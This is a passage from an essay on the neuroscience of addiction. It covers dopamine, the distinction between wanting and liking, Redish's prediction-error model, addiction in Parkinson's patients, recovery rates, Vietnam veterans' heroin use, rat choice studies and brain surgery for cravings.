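In the 1980s most neuroscientists, including Kent Berridge, thought that dopamine produced pleasure. He expected rats without dopamine to stop enjoying sugar. He and his colleagues used a toxin to destroy 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the rats' striatum, and the rats never again ate or drank of their own accord. But when sugar solution was put in their mouths, their faces showed the normal signs of liking. They could still learn to dislike a sweet taste, and a drug that acted on other brain chemicals could still increase their liking. In other experiments,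 stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food but did not make them like it more.

People show a similar pattern. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as anyone else, even when they are too apathetic to seek them out. Drugs that block dopamine receptors reduce people's desire for more cocaine or heroin without reducing the pleasure they report from taking it.

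Berridge and Robinson, in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, trace wanting to large, robust brain systems that include the dopamine fibres running to the striatum. Liking depends on smaller, more fragile systems that do not need dopamine. One of these lies inside the nucleus accumbens, which is also a main target of the dopamine fibres. A scan showing that a drug cue activates the nucleus accumbens therefore can't show by itself whether the person feels an urge, pleasure or both.

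### How drugs make wanting grow

In the 1980s researchers became interested in sensitization, the opposite of tolerance, in which a drug's effect grows with repeated use. Rats given repeated, spaced doses of amphetamine or cocaine became more active after each dose, and their brains released more dopamine. Some rats were much more susceptible than others, and the change lasted for months or years. At first hardly anyone connected this with addiction. If dopamine produced pleasure, a sensitized user should enjoy the drug more and need less of it, and nobody thought addiction worked that way.

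Robinson and Berridge (1993), in *The neural basis of drug craving*, combined the two lines of research. They proposed that in susceptible people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system over-responsive, perhaps permanently. Since dopamine drives wanting but not liking, only wanting grows. Learning then directs the wanting towards taking the drug and the things that accompany it. Someone who gave up heroin years ago might walk past the flat where she used to buy it and feel a powerful urge to take it, although she is not in withdrawal and doesn't expect to enjoy it much.

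The urge comes in bursts and depends on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes during a long flight until the plane nears its destination. The pattern of use also matters, since rats that take cocaine in short binges, as many human users do, become more sensitized than rats with continuous access for six hours a day. After heavy use, tolerance can mask sensitization for a few weeks, until the drug's after-effects wear off. Robinson and Berridge think this may help explain why craving is often stronger after a month without the drug than in the first few days.

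It is less clear whether liking falls as wanting grows. In 1993 the main illustration of the theory showed the pleasure of the drug shrinking, though according to the caption it might stay the same. Critics later objected that addicted people often enjoy their drugs as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge agree that there is little evidence of a general decline, and they accept some of the blame for the misunderstanding. They cite a ten-year study in which drinkers who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. "Wanting without liking" is therefore too strong a description of most addictions. The theory requires only that wanting increases when liking does not.

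Experimenters have made rats want something painful. They gave each rat a few encounters with a metal rod that delivered mildly painful shocks, while using light to stimulate its amygdala, a region that can activate the wanting system. An ordinary rat avoids the rod after one or two shocks, but the stimulated rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. When the experimenters paired the same stimulation with sugar, the rats pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and when they paired it with cocaine, the rats did the reverse. The stimulation did not increase liking, and the shocks remained unpleasant. These results are the clearest evidence that wanting can attach to something that gives no pleasure, though Robinson and Berridge expect only a few extreme human cases to resemble them.

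### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

The standard learning rule makes a cue's value depend on what has followed the cue in the past. Berridge and a different Robinson, Mike, designed an experiment in which rats learned to avoid a cue. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), they trained 12 rats with two metal levers that came out of opposite walls. One lever appeared just before a squirt of sugar solution in the rat's mouth. The other appeared before a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea, which made the rats gape in disgust. After at least fifty pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

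The researchers then injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone, which made their bodies react as if they were dangerously short of salt. None of these rats had ever been in that state. The next day the salt lever came out with no salt water following it, and the rats went straight to it. They sniffed and gnawed it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They were drawn to the lever from its first appearance, before any of them had tasted the salt water in their new condition. The sugar lever became no more attractive than before, and the rats still ignored a third lever that predicted nothing. Once their salt levels returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its appeal.

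The learning rule from earlier can't produce this result if V is simply a stored record of past outcomes, because every past outcome was bad. Mike Robinson and Berridge instead use a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), which recalculates the pull of a cue each time the animal meets it:

pull = (r + log κ) + γV(s′)

Here r is what the animal has learned about the cue, κ represents the current state of its body and brain, and the last term is the discounted value of what comes later. In the normal state κ is 1, so log κ is 0. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −3 and the last term is 0. If the need for salt raises log κ to 5, the lever's pull rises from −3 to +2 without any new learning. But a general increase in κ would also have made the sugar lever more attractive, which didn't happen. Something must restrict the increase to salt, and the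 formula doesn't specify what.

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes suggests an answer based on a two-part model of the brain. The learned part makes the same prediction before and after the injection, roughly that salt is about to arrive. The innate part assigns that prediction a negative value when the body has enough salt and a positive value when it doesn't. Evolution could have favored such a rule because an animal that had to discover its need for salt by trial and error might die first.

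Byrnes contrasts this with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets, then tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry. The thirsty rats chose the lever no more often than the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty seemed to know that it would help. Byrnes thinks the delay before the reward may matter. In the salt experiment, the salt arrived in the rat's mouth the instant the lever withdrew, whereas Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press the lever, walk to a container and open its flap. On his account, the innate circuits receive specific predictions, such as "salt is coming", only about the next few moments, and plans with more steps depend on learned value, which can be out of date.

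The salt experiment is a good argument against treating wanting as a record of past reward, but it does not separate wanting from liking. More than 80 per cent of the rats showed signs of liking as the lever was about to withdraw, and when the researchers later gave them the salt water, they liked that too. Wanting and liking changed together, and both became accurate about something the rats had never experienced. Mike Robinson and Berridge conclude that, in addiction, a change in the brain can produce a craving much stronger than any past reward would justify. Other evidence is needed to show that this craving can also grow without a matching increase in pleasure.

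### Wanting and pleasure in people who take dopamine drugs

In one human study, cocaine users could press either of two buttons. On some days, one button gave them a salt solution and the other gave a dose of cocaine too low to notice. They reported that both buttons were worthless and often insisted they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Another study found much the same with very low doses of morphine. The users evidently didn't need to feel pleasure, or even know they were getting a drug, for it to influence what they did. But the doses were tiny and pressing a button took little effort, so the studies don't show that a drug effect people don't notice could make anyone sell her furniture to buy drugs.

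Some people treated for Parkinson's disease allow a more direct comparison of wanting and liking. Doctors treat the disease with levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which act on dopamine receptors directly. A few patients take far more than their doctors prescribe, and some visit several neurologists to get extra prescriptions. Evans, Pavese and colleagues (2006), in *Compulsive drug use linked to sensitized ventral striatal dopamine transmission*, scanned eight such patients and eight others before and after a dose of levodopa. The dose released more dopamine in the lower striatum of the compulsive users than in that of the others. Those who released more dopamine said they wanted the drug more, but not that they liked it more.

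Incentive-sensitization theory predicts exactly this, but the study included only eight compulsive users. In a group of that size, a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a fairly strong link between dopamine and liking. The positive result for wanting is therefore more informative than the null result for liking.

Other Parkinson's patients start to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively. *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework* (Fleury, Pirondini and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this behaviour occurs with each treatment.

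| Treatment | Patients with compulsive gambling, shopping, sex or eating, or similar behaviour |
|---|---|
| Levodopa | 7.2% |
| Dopamine agonist | 14% |
| Both | 17.7% |

Estimates of how many Parkinson's patients develop strong new urges on dopamine agonists vary with which urges researchers count. Robinson and Berridge cite a figure of up to 45 per cent for urges of any kind. They also report that untreated patients are less likely than other people to misuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions, so the disease itself seems to reduce such behaviour and the treatment seems to cause it.

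The same drugs sometimes have this effect on people who take them for other conditions, such as restless legs syndrome. But Fleury and colleagues note that the problem is more common in Parkinson's patients than in people with restless legs, which suggests that changes in the diseased brain add to the risk. *How central is dopamine to pathological gambling or gambling disorder?* reports that age at onset, marital status and where patients live are also associated with these behaviours. Dopamine drugs clearly contribute, but most people who take them do not become compulsive gamblers.

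One of Fleury's findings is harder to reconcile with the theory. Some patients' moods swing with their medication, from euphoria after a dose to misery as it wears off. In the only study that has followed such patients over time, the euphoria was more strongly associated with later addiction-like behaviour than the misery was. That counts against the view that people become addicted mainly to escape distress. But Fleury and colleagues suggest that pleasure caused by dopamine may lead to compulsive behaviour, whereas Robinson and Berridge hold that dopamine does not cause pleasure. The euphoria could consist of energy and eagerness, with no change in how much the person enjoys a milkshake, but it would still feel good, and a patient might well want to feel it again.

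In two scanning studies, people dependent on opioids received heroin or a similar drug, and their striatum released no detectable extra dopamine, although the heroin users felt a euphoric high. This supports the claim that dopamine isn't pleasure, but it also casts doubt on whether dopamine can explain heroin addiction. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, reply that the volunteers had taken methadone only a day before, when tolerance would hide any sensitization. They add that the scans are insensitive, since the signal change of only 8 or 9 per cent that morphine caused in another study could reflect a nearly fivefold rise in dopamine. These replies are reasonable, but the human evidence on opioids remains thin and partly contradictory.

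### Redish's error that never goes away

In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish offered a rival explanation based on the learning rule itself. He proposed that an addictive drug, unlike an ordinary reward, raises dopamine chemically by an amount D that no expectation can cancel. In the notation used earlier, his rule for the prediction error becomes:

δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

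The error is the usual error plus D, and it is never less than D. Suppose a drug is as rewarding as the dieter's sweet, with r equal to 10, and suppose D is 4. As before, α is 0.5 and no further reward follows.

| Use of the drug | Value before | Usual error | Error with D | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Second | 7 | 3 | 7 | 10.5 |
| Third | 10.5 | −0.5 | 4 | 12.5 |
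| Fourth | 12.5 | −2.5 | 4 | 14.5 |
| Fifth | 14.5 | −4.5 | 4 | 16.5 |

From the third use onwards, the value rises by 2 each time. By the hundredth use it is 206.5, although the drug is still worth only 10. The value keeps rising only because the error has a lower limit. If D were simply added to the usual error, the value would settle at 14, where the error is 10 − 14 + 4 = 0, and the user would overrate the drug somewhat. In Redish's full model, she overrates it without limit, and eventually no job or friendship can compete.

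The model predicts that cocaine should not produce blocking, in which an animal that already expects a reward learns nothing about a second cue. If cocaine always produces a positive error, the animal never fully expects the reward and should keep learning about new cues. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 with rats that poked their noses into a hole to receive cocaine. One group first heard a tone with every injection, and then both groups received a tone and a light together with every injection. The researchers then gave the rats a new lever that switched on the light. Rats without the earlier tone training pressed the lever, but rats with it did not, which showed that blocking occurs with cocaine as it does with food.

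The mice that stimulated their own dopamine neurons with light are also evidence against Redish's theory, because the value they learned to place on the light did not keep rising. Once an animal has learned to expect artificial dopamine, its brain seems able to take it into account. A defender of Redish could reply that none of these animals had anything like twenty years of heavy use, and that the brain might fail to account for a drug's dopamine only after longer use. But endless growth in value still looks wrong as an explanation of how addiction begins.

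The two theories also describe the addicted person differently. In Redish's theory, she has learned too high a value for the drug, so some part of her brain overestimates how good the next dose will be. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, she may correctly expect the next dose to be mediocre and still want it intensely, because an over-responsive dopamine system amplifies the wanting when she encounters a cue for the drug.

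### Is the split overstated?

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, accepts that dopamine can change wanting without changing liking, but treats this as an exception. In its account, people normally want things according to how rewarding they are, and the clearest departures come from artificial interference with dopamine, as in amphetamine or cocaine addiction. Much of the evidence fits that description, since the toxin, the light in the amygdala and the Parkinson's drugs are all interventions that brains did not evolve to handle.

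Robinson and Berridge could accept that this is true of most of life and still point to cases that don't involve drugs. Some people with compulsive gambling or binge eating show strong brain responses to gambling or food cues, much as cocaine users do to cocaine cues. Uncertainty seems to make cues more attractive. Rats are more attracted to a cue that leads to a reward half the time than to one that always does, which may be part of the appeal of a slot machine. But a brain scan of a compulsive gambler can't show whether gambling changed her brain or her brain was unusual beforehand. The scans also don't measure how much she enjoys winning, so they are weaker evidence for a split between wanting and liking than the shock-rod experiment.

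Wanting and liking have no common scale, so there is no way to measure whether someone wants a drug more than she likes it. Suppose a drinker's craving rises from 4 to 8 out of 10 over ten years while her enjoyment stays at 8. These ratings show that something other than growing enjoyment raised her craving, but not that she now wants alcohol too much. One might even say that her craving has caught up with her enjoyment. This is enough for incentive-sensitization theory, but it doesn't support the popular picture of an addict who gets nothing from her drug.

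Other researchers, such as George Koob, argue that people in later stages of addiction take drugs chiefly to relieve distress. On this view, a user who gets no high may still get a great deal of relief, which a questionnaire about pleasure could miss. Robinson and Berridge reply that many people relapse when they are not distressed, and that relieving withdrawal does not cure addiction. They accept that distress motivates plenty of drug use and can make wanting stronger. How much each explanation applies probably varies from person to person.

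### What drug seeking is aligned with

Addiction is the strongest support so far for the signal standard. Like an electrode, a drug bypasses the usual sources of reward, and some people give up nearly everything else to get it. But few of them seem to want the signal itself. A man addicted to heroin wants heroin in particular. The sight of a syringe draws him, but a plate of food may not, even though it would also raise his dopamine. The rats that pursued only sugar or only cocaine were also fixed on one reward, whichever the experimenters had paired with the stimulation. This looks more like an exaggerated attachment to one object than a general search for reward.

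In Redish's theory, a drug user fails the prediction standard because her learned value no longer matches the reward. If Robinson and Berridge are right, a user could meet the standard by having accurate learned values and still want the drug far more than those values warrant. The standard is based on how good a plan seems to a person and relies on the assumption that this determines what she pursues. Addiction suggests that a person can be drawn to a plan even when it seems poor to her.

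By the pleasure standard, a drinker who enjoys alcohol as much as ever is only partly misaligned, since she is pursuing something she likes. She falls short because she no longer pursues other things she likes, or because she keeps drinking more without enjoying it more. A user who gets almost no pleasure from the drug fails the standard completely, but such users seem to be less common.

For many addicted people, the most painful conflict is with what they themselves endorse, which none of the standards measures. Some theorists hold that addiction is a choice like any other, while others hold that it is a compulsion beyond the person's control. In *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, Holton and Berridge (2014) look for a position between the two. They agree that people have little direct control over their dopamine systems, but argue that people still have some control over how those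 systems affect their actions. Similarly, in perception, someone can't decide to stop seeing a cake in front of her, but she can leave the room.

Robinson and Berridge compare the pull of a drug with the hunger of a starving person, who may dream of food and find it almost impossible to ignore. A starving person can refuse a meal once, or many times, but an addicted person meets cues almost every day, and one lapse can start a binge. If she has a 99 per cent chance of resisting each time, independently of the other times, her chance of resisting a hundred times in a row is about 37 per cent. Her relapse would then be poor evidence of what she values, because on nearly every occasion she acted on her considered wish to abstain.

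## Why most drug users do not become addicted and many addicted people quit

Most people who try alcohol, cocaine or cannabis never become addicted, and most of those who do eventually stop. This is hard to explain if one lapse in a hundred temptations is enough to start a binge, because hardly anyone should then manage to stay off a drug for long. These people have all felt what they are giving up, unlike people who turn down an imaginary machine.

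### How many users become dependent

Surveys usually count someone as dependent on a drug if she had at least three of seven symptoms within a year. The symptoms include tolerance, withdrawal, taking more than she intended and failing to stop after vowing to. In 2011 Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a large American survey to estimate how likely a user of each drug is to become dependent on it. The first two columns of figures below are their estimates, as Drug Policy Facts quotes them. In *Quitting Drugs* (2013), the psychologist Gene Heyman used data from the same survey to work out how long it takes half of dependent users to quit.

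| Drug | Dependent within ten years of first use | Dependent at some point in life | Years until half of dependent users have quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% | 30 |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% | 16 |
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% | 4 |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% | 6 |

*Epidemiologic Analysis of Alcohol and Tobacco Use* reports lower figures from an older survey, in which about 15 per cent of alcohol users and 32 per cent of tobacco users aged 15 to 54 had become dependent. These figures are lower partly because the survey counted only people who had already become dependent, while Lopez-Quintero's lifetime figures also allow for those who will become dependent later. All these numbers rely on people's memories of their own symptoms, sometimes decades afterwards, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable. The ranking is more reliable, and Cougle (2021) notes that studies typically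 find nicotine the most addictive of the four drugs and cannabis the least.

Nicotine's position at the top is hard to square with the idea that drugs addict people by producing the strongest reward signal. Hardly anyone would give up a career for the feeling of a cigarette, yet two-thirds of users become dependent, and half of those take thirty years or more to stop. Cigarettes are legal, cheap enough to smoke all day, and compatible with holding down a job. A smoker gets thousands of small rewards a year, each with its own cues, and for a long time suffers almost no consequences. Cocaine is far more intense, but it soon causes problems for the user. The strength of each dose probably matters less than how often a person can take the drug before it disrupts her life.

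A user's circumstances matter too. Cougle lists low income, little education and psychiatric illness among the predictors of who goes from first use to dependence.

### How many quit

Heyman used four national surveys in the United States to calculate what share of people who had ever been dependent on a drug other than alcohol or nicotine had not met the criteria for dependence in the past year. The share was 57 per cent in the first survey, from the early 1980s, and 76, 83 and 81 per cent in the three later ones. Some of the difference is due to definitions, since the first survey required former users to have no symptoms and the later ones allowed two. Heyman found that addiction had the highest rate of remission among psychiatric disorders.

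The timing of recovery is just as interesting. Heyman found that a simple curve fits the data for cocaine, cannabis and alcohol:

share who have quit after Y years = A(1 − e^(−rY))

Here A is the share of dependent users who will ever quit, and r sets how fast they do it. For cocaine A is 0.98 and r is 0.17, and for alcohol A is 0.95 and r is 0.05. After ten years, about 80 per cent of people who became dependent on cocaine have quit, compared with about 37 per cent for alcohol. The curve has this shape when the same proportion of the remaining users, about one in six for cocaine, quits every year, however long they have been dependent.

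A steady quitting rate fits badly with Redish's original theory, in which the learned value of a drug climbs with every dose. If it did, someone in her tenth year of cocaine use should find it much harder to stop than someone in her second. But a steady rate for the whole group doesn't mean that each person's chances stay the same. People who find it easy to quit leave first, so the rate should fall over time. If it doesn't, quitting may be getting easier or more attractive as the years pass, perhaps because of a child, a better job or a frightening visit to the doctor. The data for later years are also thin, because few cocaine users are still dependent by then.

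Doctors tend to see much worse outcomes. *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder* cites records from 1943 of patients who left the federal hospital for addiction in Lexington, Kentucky. Six months later, only 13 per cent of the voluntary patients were abstinent. The survey and clinic findings can both be accurate, because people who quit on their own never reach a clinic, and those who do reach one more often have other psychiatric disorders. Even among patients, long-term outcomes look better than those in the first year. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* followed Australians dependent on heroin and found that the share who had used it in the past month fell from 98.7 per cent to 24.4 per cent over 18 to 20 years, with almost all of the fall in the first 11 years. However, figures like these somewhat understate heroin's harm, because it kills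 many users and the dead cannot be interviewed.

Heyman warns that a person who no longer meets the criteria for cocaine dependence may be dependent on something else, and may relapse the next year. About 5 per cent of dependent cocaine users were still using heavily well into their forties. Black Americans dependent on cocaine were about half as likely as white Americans to quit in any given year. Both groups used the same drug, so the difference must lie in their circumstances, including the alternatives to drug use available to them.

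### Soldiers who left heroin behind in Vietnam

The most famous evidence on quitting comes from American soldiers. In 1971 two congressmen returned from Vietnam claiming that 10 to 15 per cent of servicemen there were addicted to heroin. President Nixon feared that they would bring the habit home. His drug adviser, Jerome Jaffe, arranged for the army to test every soldier's urine before departure. Anyone who tested positive had to undergo detoxification, which delayed his flight by two weeks, but he was not otherwise punished. Jaffe also asked the sociologist Lee Robins to find out what happened to the men afterwards.

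*Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) reviews Robins' methods and findings. She chose 450 enlisted men at random from those who came home in September 1971, and another 450 who had tested positive for opiates that month. Her team traced and interviewed 95 per cent of them 8 to 12 months after their return, and got urine samples from 92 per cent. The samples generally agreed with what the men said about their drug use, and army records provided a further check.

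In the random sample, 34 per cent had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20 per cent had used it heavily enough to have withdrawal symptoms for two days or more. Most users smoked it in cigarettes, and 9 per cent injected it. They took it to get high and to cope with boredom, homesickness and bad sleep. After they came home, 10 per cent of all the veterans tried heroin, but just under 1 per cent became addicted again in the first year. That is about one in twenty of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam, and *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* gives the same figure. Over three years, 5 per cent of the veterans were addicted for some period, which is at most a quarter of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam.

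Many people refused to believe this. Earlier follow-up studies in the United States had found that more than 90 per cent of treated heroin addicts relapsed within a year. Some suspected a cover-up, but an investigative journalist looked for fraud and found none.

Most of the men said that heroin was easy to get where they lived, so they had not simply lost access to it. When Robins asked why they hadn't used it, they mainly mentioned fear of addiction, ill health and arrest, and the strong disapproval of friends and family. Heroin was also weaker and more expensive in the United States, where a single bag cost $20 and was about 10 per cent pure, so users had to inject it to get much effect. In Vietnam, a day's supply cost $6 and was about 90 per cent pure.

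Points, a site on the history of drugs, gives much of the credit to treatment on demand, methadone, support from other veterans and a change of surroundings. The change of surroundings surely helped. Incentive-sensitization theory holds that wanting depends on cues, and the men had left most of theirs in Vietnam. Treatment is a weaker explanation for what happened after they got home. Hall and Weier report that very few of the re-addicted veterans sought treatment, and that those who did relapsed about as often as patients at Lexington.

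The men who became addicted again had usually used opiates before the war and injected heroin during it. Most heroin users in Vietnam took it for less than a year, and not every day, so the study doesn't show that any long-term heroin injector could quit by moving somewhere else. Popular versions of the story also tend to omit that heavy drinking rose after the men came home, especially among those who had used heroin. Three years later, alcohol was a major problem for more than a third of the veterans. Access to alcohol had been limited in Vietnam, where many of the men were under 21 and the army allowed enlisted men only beer. Some of them seem to have gone back to alcohol when it became easier to get than heroin.

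Still, these hundreds of young men knew how heroin felt and could have had more of it. A person who cared only about the next burst of reward would have looked for a dealer, but one who cared about reward over a lifetime might well have stayed away, for the same reasons the men gave (prison, illness, an angry family). The study therefore counts against the short-sighted form of the signal standard much more than the far-sighted one. Robins's interviews also did not establish how much the men still craved heroin, and a man who no longer wanted it had no craving to overcome when he turned it down.

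### What rats choose when they have a choice

In the usual experiment on addiction, a rat sits in a bare box with one lever that delivers a drug. Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, added a second lever that gave the rat twenty seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats tried each lever twice, then made eight choices, ten minutes apart, between the sweet water and an intravenous injection of cocaine. They were not short of food or water. The group preferred the sweet water by the second day, and 94 per cent of the rats eventually preferred it.

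The researchers tried hard to make cocaine win:

- They raised the dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions.
- They delayed the sweet water by up to 18 seconds, so that it arrived later than the effect of the cocaine.
- They raised the price of both rewards from two presses to eight, which only strengthened the preference for sweet water.
- They gave 11 rats cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks. The rats' daily intake more than tripled, a standard sign of addiction in animals, but none of them preferred cocaine once sweet water was available.

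The dose test bears most directly on reward. Higher doses made the rats run around more, so the cocaine was certainly having a greater effect on their brains, but their choices didn't change. If rats simply took whichever option released the most dopamine, we would expect more cocaine to attract at least some of them, as stronger light did with many of Pascoli's mice. The two results are hard to reconcile, though a drug that acts on the whole body for minutes is much less precise than a burst of light aimed at the dopamine neurons.

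Saccharin is also an artificial reward, since it tastes sweet without containing sugar and rats' ancestors never encountered anything like it, so this result doesn't show that natural rewards beat artificial ones. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that rats prefer saccharin to cocaine because sweet receptors evolved where sugar was scarce and now send the brain an abnormally large reward signal. Rats also preferred ordinary sugar to cocaine when it was as sweet as the saccharin. If the explanation is right, the rats were following the strongest reward signal. But nobody measured that signal, and concluding from the rats' choice that sweetness must have produced more reward would be the circular reasoning that Collman warned of.

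A later study, *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, measured how many times more work the rival reward had to require than cocaine before rats became indifferent between the two. Most rats ranked cocaine low, and a few preferred it. The study suggests that the majority may be resilient to addiction, and that they take cocaine in a box with one lever because nothing better is available. If so, conclusions about human nature drawn from rats in bare boxes are open to doubt.

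Company can also be an alternative to drugs. In experiments by Marco Venniro and colleagues, one lever gave a rat cocaine and another gave it access to a fellow rat. *What does a dollar mean to you?* reports that every rat chose company every time, unless the experimenters delayed the meeting considerably or punished the rat for choosing it. Those exceptions matter because human company is often delayed, and for someone who has stolen from her family, it may come with punishment. The rats may also have been unusually keen on company because, as *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* explains, they had started out sharing a cage with the partner they later had to work to see.

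A rat that picks company over cocaine is probably not defying its reward circuitry. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* reports that rats learned to work for time with young rats and came to prefer the place where they had met them. The researchers then reactivated the neurons that these meetings had activated, and the rats worked for that too, much as Olds's rats worked for electrical current. Company and cocaine seem to be competing rewards within the same system. A drug can act on that system directly, but this doesn't guarantee that the animal will choose it.

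In 1991 Stephen Higgins's group offered cocaine users education about the drug's effects and vouchers, exchangeable for goods and services, for staying off it. *Bridging the Gap* reports that they abstained for significantly longer than people in a 12-step programme. The two groups differed in more than the vouchers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the vouchers' effect. But a voucher's value is entirely learned, and if it can influence someone addicted to cocaine, the drug doesn't completely control her behaviour. The Lexington records tentatively suggest the same. Patients who had come as a condition of probation or parole did about twice as well as volunteers, with 27 and 31 per cent abstinent at six months, perhaps because they had a prison sentence to avoid.

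### A disorder of choice or a disease of the brain

Heyman argues from this kind of evidence that most addicted people recover, often in their twenties and often without treatment. He was responding to leading American researchers who had described addiction as a chronic, relapsing disease that, like diabetes or asthma, calls for long-term or lifelong treatment. He regards addiction as a disorder of choice, in which people still weigh costs and benefits, but badly. Satel and Lilienfeld (2014), in *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy*, agree that calling addiction a brain disease hides people's capacity to respond to incentives. They add that people take drugs for reasons, which become obvious when someone quits and still struggles to build a life worth having.

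*Addiction as a brain disease revised* (Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues, 2021) continues to defend the disease view, and some of these objections have good answers. High recovery rates are evidence against calling addiction chronic, but it could still be a disease, since many diseases clear up. A person can also respond to incentives even if her brain isn't working normally, just as someone with a bad back can lift a piano off her child and still be in pain when she picks up the shopping. I think the most important answer is that doctors are describing the people who haven't recovered, and an average recovery time of a few years is little guide to the condition of a man who has tried to stop heroin eleven times.

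Both sides accept that drugs change the brain, so brain scans won't settle the argument. The neuroscientist Marc Lewis (2017), in *Addiction and the Brain*, argues that these changes resemble those that occur whenever people repeatedly pursue something they want very much, including when they fall in love. He therefore prefers to call addiction "deep learning". A 2026 review, *Beyond the brain circuit*, takes a similar view. It treats the changes as real but sensitive to context, so a brain that adapted to one set of conditions can adapt to another.

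Much of this looks like a dispute about the word "disease", with money and stigma at stake. Both sides can accept that an addicted person's drug use responds to price, company, vouchers and the threat of prison, though less than she would like. Her drug use is therefore still connected to the rest of what she values. In terms of alignment, most addicted people seem to fall somewhere between a learner with accurate values, who would need no help to act on them, and a learner wholly captured by one signal, who would not respond to a family's disapproval. Where they fall also seems to change over time.

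### People who ask to have a craving removed

Some people try to get rid of a craving, not just resist it. Researchers are testing semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, in people who drink heavily. But an injection is fairly easy to accept, so a person might agree to one without caring much about losing the craving. Willingness to have brain surgery is a better test of how much someone wants it gone.

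Levin-Carrion, Riestra and colleagues (2026), in *Rewiring reward in addiction*, reviewed 47 human and animal studies of two kinds of operation. One is deep brain stimulation, usually in or near the nucleus accumbens, which doctors can adjust or switch off. The other, which surgeons have performed most often in China, uses heat to permanently destroy a small part of the nucleus accumbens.

The best evidence comes from a German trial with 12 people whose severe alcohol addiction had resisted other treatment. Some had the current on from the start and the others waited six months, and neither patients nor investigators knew who was in which group. Across the whole trial, the share of days without alcohol rose from 28 per cent before the operation to 56 per cent at six months and 74 per cent at eighteen. Scores on a craving questionnaire fell from 21 to about 6. Expectation could explain part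 of that improvement. The blinded comparison also favoured stimulation, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The patients whose current was on had fewer signs of anhedonia, the inability to enjoy things, so they apparently craved alcohol less without losing their capacity for enjoyment.

For heroin the studies are smaller or less well controlled:

| Treatment | Patients | Outcome |
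|---|---|---|
| Stimulation, heroin | 8 | 5 abstinent for over three years, 2 relapsed within a year, 1 lost to follow-up |
| Stimulation, several drugs | 4 | 2 abstinent, for over 1,150 and over 520 days |
| Destruction of tissue, opiates | 28 | Relapse rate 7.7% within a month, 57.5% after more than six months |
| Destruction of tissue, heroin | 78 | 53.8% abstinent after four years |

In the last study, surgeons randomly assigned every patient to one of four versions of the operation. Four years later, about three-quarters of the patients in two of the groups were abstinent, compared with only about 30 per cent in the other two. All the patients had presumably wanted to quit, so their motivation can't easily explain the gap. Where and how the surgeons made the lesion apparently mattered a great deal, which suggests that a craving can persist despite a sincere wish to be rid of it and then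 subside after a change in the tissue.

One man, however, stayed off heroin through nine months of sham stimulation, without knowing that his device was off. Because it was off, the current did not keep him abstinent in those months. Doctors later removed the device.

The harms are serious. In the study of 78 patients, the surgeons reported psychological side effects in about a quarter of those they assessed, though they described most as temporary. In the group of 28, four had temporary memory problems and two had mild personality changes. Stimulation has caused spells of hypomania, an abnormally high and driven mood. In one heroin user, stimulation through some of the electrode's contacts increased both his craving and his heroin use. In another study, surgeons partly destroyed the nucleus accumbens of heroin users to remove their desire for the drug, but the operation apparently left them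 with more appetite for food and a stronger sex drive.

Stimulation may also sometimes work by supplying a reward of its own. Levin-Carrion and colleagues mention rats that preferred whichever pattern of stimulation delivered more pulses. Surgeons operating on heroin users often produced a euphoria like that of heroin when they stimulated the nucleus accumbens and amygdala together. A patient who stops drinking because a device supplies some of the reward that alcohol did has not overcome her reward circuitry, and she may not know that the device is replacing the alcohol.

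### Where the wish to stop wanting comes from

A person who asks a surgeon to remove a craving may be motivated by her own reward circuitry. Craving is unpleasant, particularly when she can't or won't satisfy it. She may also have lost health, money and friends because of the drug, and her reward circuitry responds to those losses too. Nearly all the reasons that Robins's veterans gave were of this sort. A third of the men had used heroin in Vietnam, far from any disapproving family. That is roughly what one would expect if approval supplied much of the motive for staying clean, although price and purity changed at the same time.

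Approval can also come from outside pressure. Levin-Carrion and colleagues note that such pressure, from families and institutions, makes it hard to be sure that a patient has freely agreed to surgery. A patient who signs the consent form to please her mother is choosing one reward over another, and we don't need a higher self to explain her choice.

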